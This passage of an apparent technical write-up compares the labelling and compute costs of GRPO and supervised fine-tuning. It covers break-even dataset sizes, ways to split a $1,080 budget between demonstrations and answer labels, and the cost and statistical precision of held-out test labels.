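| Expert answers, solutions by a teacher model | $10.0023 | $10 | $1,002.73 | $1,080 | about 34,000 examples |

GRPO saves money when an expert needs far more time to write a worked solution than an answer. Its computing cost exceeds its savings on labels when annotators are cheap and the dataset is small, or when a teacher model can write the solutions. In the last row, the expert supplies the same hundred answers for both methods, and the teacher writes each short grade-school solution for a fraction of a cent. A 6,000-token trace would cost about 1.5 cents at the same token price, and SFT would still be cheaper up to about 5,000 examples.

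The table's figures are for one run of each method. If each method is run ten times to tune its settings, GRPO becomes cheaper only from 26 examples in the first row and about 1,550 in the third. The table also compares only costs, and a hundred demonstrations may teach the model more or less than a hundred answer labels.

At the first row's prices, $1,080 would pay for 26 demonstrations and SFT, or for 100 answer labels and GRPO. A third option for the same money is 8 demonstrations, 67 further answer labels and both stages of training. This gives GRPO 75 prompts with known answers, if it can reuse the 8 from SFT. The third option suits a model that rarely produces an answer the verifier can read, but a model that already produces readable answers may gain more from the 25 extra prompts in the GRPO-only plan.

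None of these plans includes labels for testing. Fifty held-out answers would cost another $500, more than six times as much as the GRPO run. With that many, an accuracy estimate near 50% would have a standard error of about seven percentage points.
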